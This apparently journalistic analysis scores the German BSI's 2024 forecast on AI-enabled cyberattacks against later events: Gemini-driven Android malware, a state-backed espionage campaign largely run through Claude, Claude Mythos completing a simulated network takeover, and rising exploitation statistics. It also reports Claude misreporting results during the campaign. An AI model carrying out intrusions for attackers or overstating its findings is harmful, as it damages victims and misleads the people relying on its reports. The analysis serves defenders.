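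The most advanced case in the May report is PROMPTSPY, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to an Android phone. It sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which returns the next tap or swipe for the malware to carry out. The attacker can therefore leave part of the work to the model. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

PROMPTSPY is an example of AI *operating* malware, whereas the highest level in the BSI's assessment concerned AI *writing* it. None of the cases in Google's reports involves advanced new malware that a model conceived and wrote without a person in charge. Such malware could exist without appearing in the reports, because Google sees misuse of its own models best, and an attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no record with any AI company.

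### Fewer new variants by email

The BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) reports that Germany saw 20 percent fewer new malware variants spread by email in the twelve months to the end of June 2026 than in the previous reporting period. If AI makes both phishing and malware easier, one would expect a large increase. The summary is part of the agency's annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026).

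This is modest evidence that automatic alteration had not reached mass email, since automatically altered copies should increase the number of variants. It is much weaker evidence about phishing, because a message that links to a fake login page carries no malware and so isn't included in this count, regardless of how well its German is written.

The BSI attributes this to attackers moving to vulnerabilities in systems they can reach directly from the internet. It recorded 57 percent more scans for such vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit them without sending an email or relying on an employee's mistake. The agency dates the shift back "several years". Slides from a BSI talk in November 2025, on the website of the German computer science society Gesellschaft für Informatik, already list web-facing systems and exploits as growing concerns.

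The 2024 paper said that misuse of AI was visible mainly in social engineering and malicious code. This was a fair account of what attackers were then doing with AI, but it could mislead anyone who used it to predict where the next attack would come from. A company that improved its email training and neglected its firewall would have prepared for only part of the threat, and the neglected part became more dangerous when attackers later used AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Plattner's advice was broader than the paper's emphasis, because faster patching protects the systems that attackers now scan for. The Talos figures are a good reason to keep taking email attacks seriously.

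### The verdict on each claim

The BSI was right in 2024 that spelling and phrasing no longer exposed a phishing message. The paper's phrase "unprecedented quality" is fair for messages from attackers who know no German, and for tailored messages that cost no more than mass mail. It overstates the change for the best attackers, who could already write messages as good as these. The paper made no measurable forecast about whether AI would increase the number of successful attacks, and the data don't clearly show whether it has.

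The BSI was correct that LLMs can write simple malware, and they can now write more than that. It described the automatic alteration of malware as mostly research, which was accurate in 2024 and roughly accurate in mid-2025. By May 2026 that description was out of date, at least for disguising code before an attack.

The cases Google has published do not contradict the claim about advanced malware, but mainly because the claim covers only what a model can write "on its own". That excludes anything a competent programmer produces with a model's help, where most of the progress has been. The distinction offers defenders little reassurance, since the damage is the same whoever wrote the code.

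## Fully automated attacks: forecast and outcome

The BSI was most reassuring about fully automated attacks. Its paper called AI agents that break in on their own "unlikely" to appear soon, and its announcement called them "highly unlikely", but the two describe different agents. The agents in the paper, as heise online quotes it, can "independently compromise any infrastructure". The announcement on Silicon Saxony omits "any", so its agents only have to compromise IT infrastructure "completely independently".

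That missing word matters more than the added "highly", because an agent that takes over one neglected company network without human help would refute the announcement but not the paper's sentence.

The BSI knew of no tool that automated the whole process from choosing a target to getting inside it. But it called full automation an intensively researched area, expected more projects and tools, and did not say when they would get past the proof-of-concept stage. Taken with the word "unlikely", these statements are noticeably less reassuring than the one sentence most people quoted.

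The agency reported that, as of April 2024, no AI could find and exploit zero-day flaws on its own. This finding did not predict whether that would change. Attackers without zero-days depend on victims who haven't patched, so the finding was a large part of why the threat looked manageable.

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to run most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September, almost seventeen months after the date on the BSI's paper, and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

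Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People intervened perhaps four to six times per campaign, for example to approve the move from examining systems to breaking in, or to decide what data to take.

Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret it had found. Someone had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

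The 80 to 90 percent figure measures how much of the labour was automated, not who controlled the operation. Whoever picks the targets and approves the break-in is still running it, even if they do little of the work themselves. Labour is what matters to a defender, though, because the number of skilled staff used to limit how many victims a group could attack at once, and this group needed very few skilled staff.

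### Claude Mythos and the end of the zero-day finding

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to release it publicly, but gave firms such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft access under the name Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* quotes Plattner as expecting "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities", and notes that attackers could be expected to get similar capabilities soon.

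So the BSI's zero-day finding was out of date within two years. The agency confirmed this in its annual report that November, which describes AI agents that find vulnerabilities, develop exploits for them and chain several flaws into new routes of attack. The BSI adds that this helps intruders both break into a network and spread inside it. In 2024 neither the BSI nor the NCSC had expected AI to help much once intruders were inside.

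The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos attack a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even if it is 30 percent, much depends on the word "any". Suppose an attacker points the model at five separate networks, all as hard as the simulated one. The chance that it breaks into at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, while the chance that it breaks into all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. The first figure is enough for a criminal, but the BSI's sentence in the paper requires something closer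 to the second. The simulation is also easier than a real network in one important way, because a real victim may notice the intruder and respond.

### Warnings, then attacks

The BSI's tone changed quickly. In a mid-2026 security warning quoted by Silicon Saxony, it wrote that AI was changing attacks so drastically that "previously viable defense assumptions are coming under considerable pressure". In early August, the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service jointly predicted that the threat would worsen as models improved, according to *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026).

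The OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) summarizes the August warning and mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents exploited vulnerabilities autonomously. Such incidents would bear directly on the forecast, but this is weak evidence because an AI wrote the summary, it gives no details of the incidents, and the OECD's database classifies the case as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm.

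CyberScoop reported that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. By 1 December two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

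One German example of the pressure on defenders is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that researchers used AI models to find the flaws, which had been in the code for more than ten years. Technical details leaked before the official fix on 21 October, and thousands of attempted attacks followed within hours of the fix. Companies, town administrations, hospitals and universities took web servers offline as a precaution, which disrupted their online services whether or not any attack succeeded.

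### "Tense to critical"

On 19 November 2026, the BSI raised its rating of Germany's IT security from "tense" to "tense to critical", citing developments in AI and in the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Frischholz reports in *BSI-Lagebild* (2026) that the agency also cited the geopolitical situation. The BSI's report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so it includes the espionage campaign and the arrival of Mythos but none of the autumn attacks.

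The BSI also introduced a Cyber Index, which sets 2024 at 100 points. It averaged 170 over the year, 50 percent more than in the year before. Grams IT's *BSI-Lagebericht 2026* (2026) gives the quarterly course: around 130 until the end of 2025, then 181, then 238. The index combines three scores:

| Score | What it tracks | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | Vulnerable systems that attackers could exploit | +117% |
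| Attacks | Attacks of all kinds | +9% |
| Impact | Damage from successful attacks | +33% |

The published figures are consistent with an overall index that is a simple average of the three scores. The attack score averaged 123 and the impact score 168, so an overall score of 170 implies about 219 for the attack surface. The percentages in the table imply previous-year scores of roughly 101 for the attack surface, 113 for attacks and 126 for impact. These average 113, and 170 is indeed 50 percent more than that. On this reconstruction, the growing attack surface accounts for about 70 percent of the index's rise, greater damage for about 25 percent and additional attacks for about 6 percent.

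Those 6 percent are easy to miss because the most quoted number about attacks is the 48 percent rise in exploitation attacks. Knauth (2026), in *Lagebericht zu IT-Sicherheit*, presents this as the increase in attacks generally. As mailbox explains, total attacks grew by just 9 percent, and exploitation accounts for nearly all of that growth.

Grams IT points out that the index leaves out resilience, meaning how well organizations defend themselves, and argues that it can therefore only rise or stagnate. But the index could also fall, because patching servers would shrink the vulnerable attack surface and containing intrusions sooner would reduce the damage. The index does not capture good defence that hasn't yet affected either score.

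### Eight days

The BSI's most alarming figure is its "time to exploit", which Frischholz defines as the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known exploitation. It was 53 days in the year to June 2025, 25 days in the following year, and 8 days in the second quarter of 2026.

The eight-day average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, not all of the 160 new flaws a day that Grams IT reports. Some attacks come much sooner, so companies cannot count on having eight days to patch. In December 2025, attackers began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, within hours after someone published a demonstration. LKZ's *Experte* (2026) gives the time to exploit new flaws as minutes or hours by October 2026.

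The eight-day average is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, attackers exploit zero-days before disclosure. If the BSI counts these as zero or as negative numbers, a growing share of zero-days would lower the average even if attackers took as long as ever to exploit flaws that were already public. Second, if the BSI groups flaws by disclosure date, the second-quarter figure is still missing flaws from the spring of 2026 that attackers first exploit in the winter, and it will rise when they are added. The fall from 53 to 25 days over full years is more reliable evidence, and it is still worrying.

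### How much of this is AI?

The BSI clearly believes that AI is the main cause, but its figures can't show that because none of them separates attacks that used AI from the rest.

The increases in exploitation attacks and in scans for vulnerabilities (up 57 percent) were measured with honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked. Honeypots do not record whether a person, an ordinary script or a language model launched an attack, and criminals were scanning the whole internet automatically long before language models existed. The BSI is careful on this point in places, writing that advanced AI "will significantly accelerate" a trend towards exploitation that was already under way.

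Other parts of the index reflect causes that have little to do with AI. The BSI attributes the larger attack surface to AI and to internet-connected household devices. Knauth reports that the agency notified internet providers of about 75,400 infected systems a day, 89 percent more than a year earlier. Most were Android devices such as cheap television boxes, some of which leave the factory with malware already installed. The impact score rose partly because victims who paid ransoms paid much more.

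Defenders' use of AI may also push the index up. The BSI counted 35 percent more new vulnerabilities, and a flaw enters such counts when someone reports it, often a researcher or the software's maker. Frischholz cites a tracker by the research group Epoch AI in which the number of high-severity flaws rose from 271 in February 2026 to 2,910 in September. Finding these flaws, which already existed, eventually makes software safer, but until everyone has installed the patches, attackers can also learn from the reports which flaws to exploit.

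The timing gives some support to the BSI's view, since the index jumped in the first half of 2026, when models were improving fast. But the index had already reached 181 in the first quarter, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the time to exploit had been falling since the third quarter of 2024, when it was 61 days. AI probably explains a good part of the acceleration, but these data are not enough to calculate its share.

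### Scoring the forecast

The forecast has no date, so scoring it requires choosing some. The table uses 12, 24 and 30 months after April 2024. It also uses three readings of the forecast: the paper's wording, the announcement's wording, and a loose reading in which AI only has to carry out most steps of a real attack.

| Date | Any infrastructure, no human | Some real infrastructure, no human | Most steps of a real attack |
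|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Held | Held | Held |
| April 2026 | Held | Held, though close to failing in simulation | Failed |
| October 2026 | Held | Uncertain | Failed |

A year later, the BSI's forecast looked right under every interpretation. When the NCSC revised its own forecast in May 2025, it still rated fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely up to 2027.

The loose reading proved wrong in September 2025, with the espionage campaign. The BSI never denied that AI would do most of the work in an attack, though. It said that AI could already automate parts of one, and it set no limit on how large those parts could be. The loose reading is still a better test of whether the paper prepared its readers for what came, and someone who remembered only "agents: unlikely" would have been badly surprised.

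The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Mythos took over a simulated network from start to finish, but the BSI's forecast was about what would be available, and attackers couldn't get Mythos in April 2026. By October they had capable agents, but it is unclear from the public record whether any of these agents broke into a real network with no human decision after the start. The Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* says that such models "remain tools, not autonomous actors". That may be true of what the models understand, but it doesn't address the practical question of how often a person has to intervene.

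Read strictly, the forecast still holds and seems unlikely to fail soon, since no human team can compromise whatever infrastructure it chooses either. But the forecast is not a useful warning of growing AI capabilities, because it sets the bar above the best human hackers and can stay correct even as machines overtake nearly all of them.

The choice between "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" affects the score too. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The BSI gave no numbers, but on the British yardstick "unlikely" is around 30 percent and "highly unlikely" around 15. These probabilities score 0.09 and 0.02 if no such agent appears, and 0.49 and 0.72 if one does. The firmer wording in the announcement therefore scores slightly better if the BSI was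 right and much worse if it was wrong. The announcement also applied that wording to the version of the claim that is easier to refute.

### Did the forecast fail, or the assumption?

The BSI's obvious defence is that its forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI and stopped applying when one came. The agency's language in 2026 supports this. Plattner spoke of a "disruption" that had set new standards, and she expected upheavals from Mythos, as one would after a breakthrough.

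The defence holds up reasonably well for zero-days and for anything after April 2026, but not for the espionage campaign, which took place seven months before the Mythos announcement and used a model available to ordinary customers. Excusing the forecast in that case requires an earlier breakthrough. This could be the "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. But then the assumption would have failed within five months of the paper's publication, and the BSI didn't tell its readers that the forecast no longer applied.

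The BSI never defined a breakthrough, so its defenders can decide afterward what counted as one to fit whatever went wrong. If Plattner's assumption was really an expectation, it was wrong.

A better defence is that thirty months is no longer the near future. Nothing on record from the first year contradicts the BSI's forecast, and a short paper about a fast-moving technology can hardly be expected to stay accurate for much longer. But a forecast that holds for only about a year needs replacing every year, and the paper is still at version 1.0.

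### Old weaknesses and new ones

The NCSC's observation about the autumn attacks is reassuring for a different reason. If the attacks weren't novel and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, then automation has changed how often attackers try to break in, but existing defences still work.

At the end of October 2025, according to mailbox, 92 percent of the roughly 33,000 Exchange email servers in Germany that were openly reachable from the internet ran outdated versions. The BSI found that attackers go for easy targets, especially smaller companies and local authorities, and in December 2026 Plattner again called the protection of German companies, public bodies and critical infrastructure inadequate, as *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026) reports.

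This supports the BSI's 2024 advice more than its forecast, but it is only partly reassuring, because old weaknesses that nobody had exploited can now become new problems. A badly maintained server used to have a fair chance of being overlooked because attackers had limited time. Cheap agents that run continuously remove that chance.

Patching will not be enough either if the BSI's latest forecast is right. Grams IT reports that the agency expects most of the vulnerabilities exploited between July 2026 and June 2027 to be zero-days. The NCSC could still be right, because the BSI is counting flaws and the NCSC is counting attacks. If attackers used a hundred zero-days once each and one old flaw against ten thousand unpatched servers, most of the exploited flaws would be zero-days, but the old flaw would cause most of the damage.
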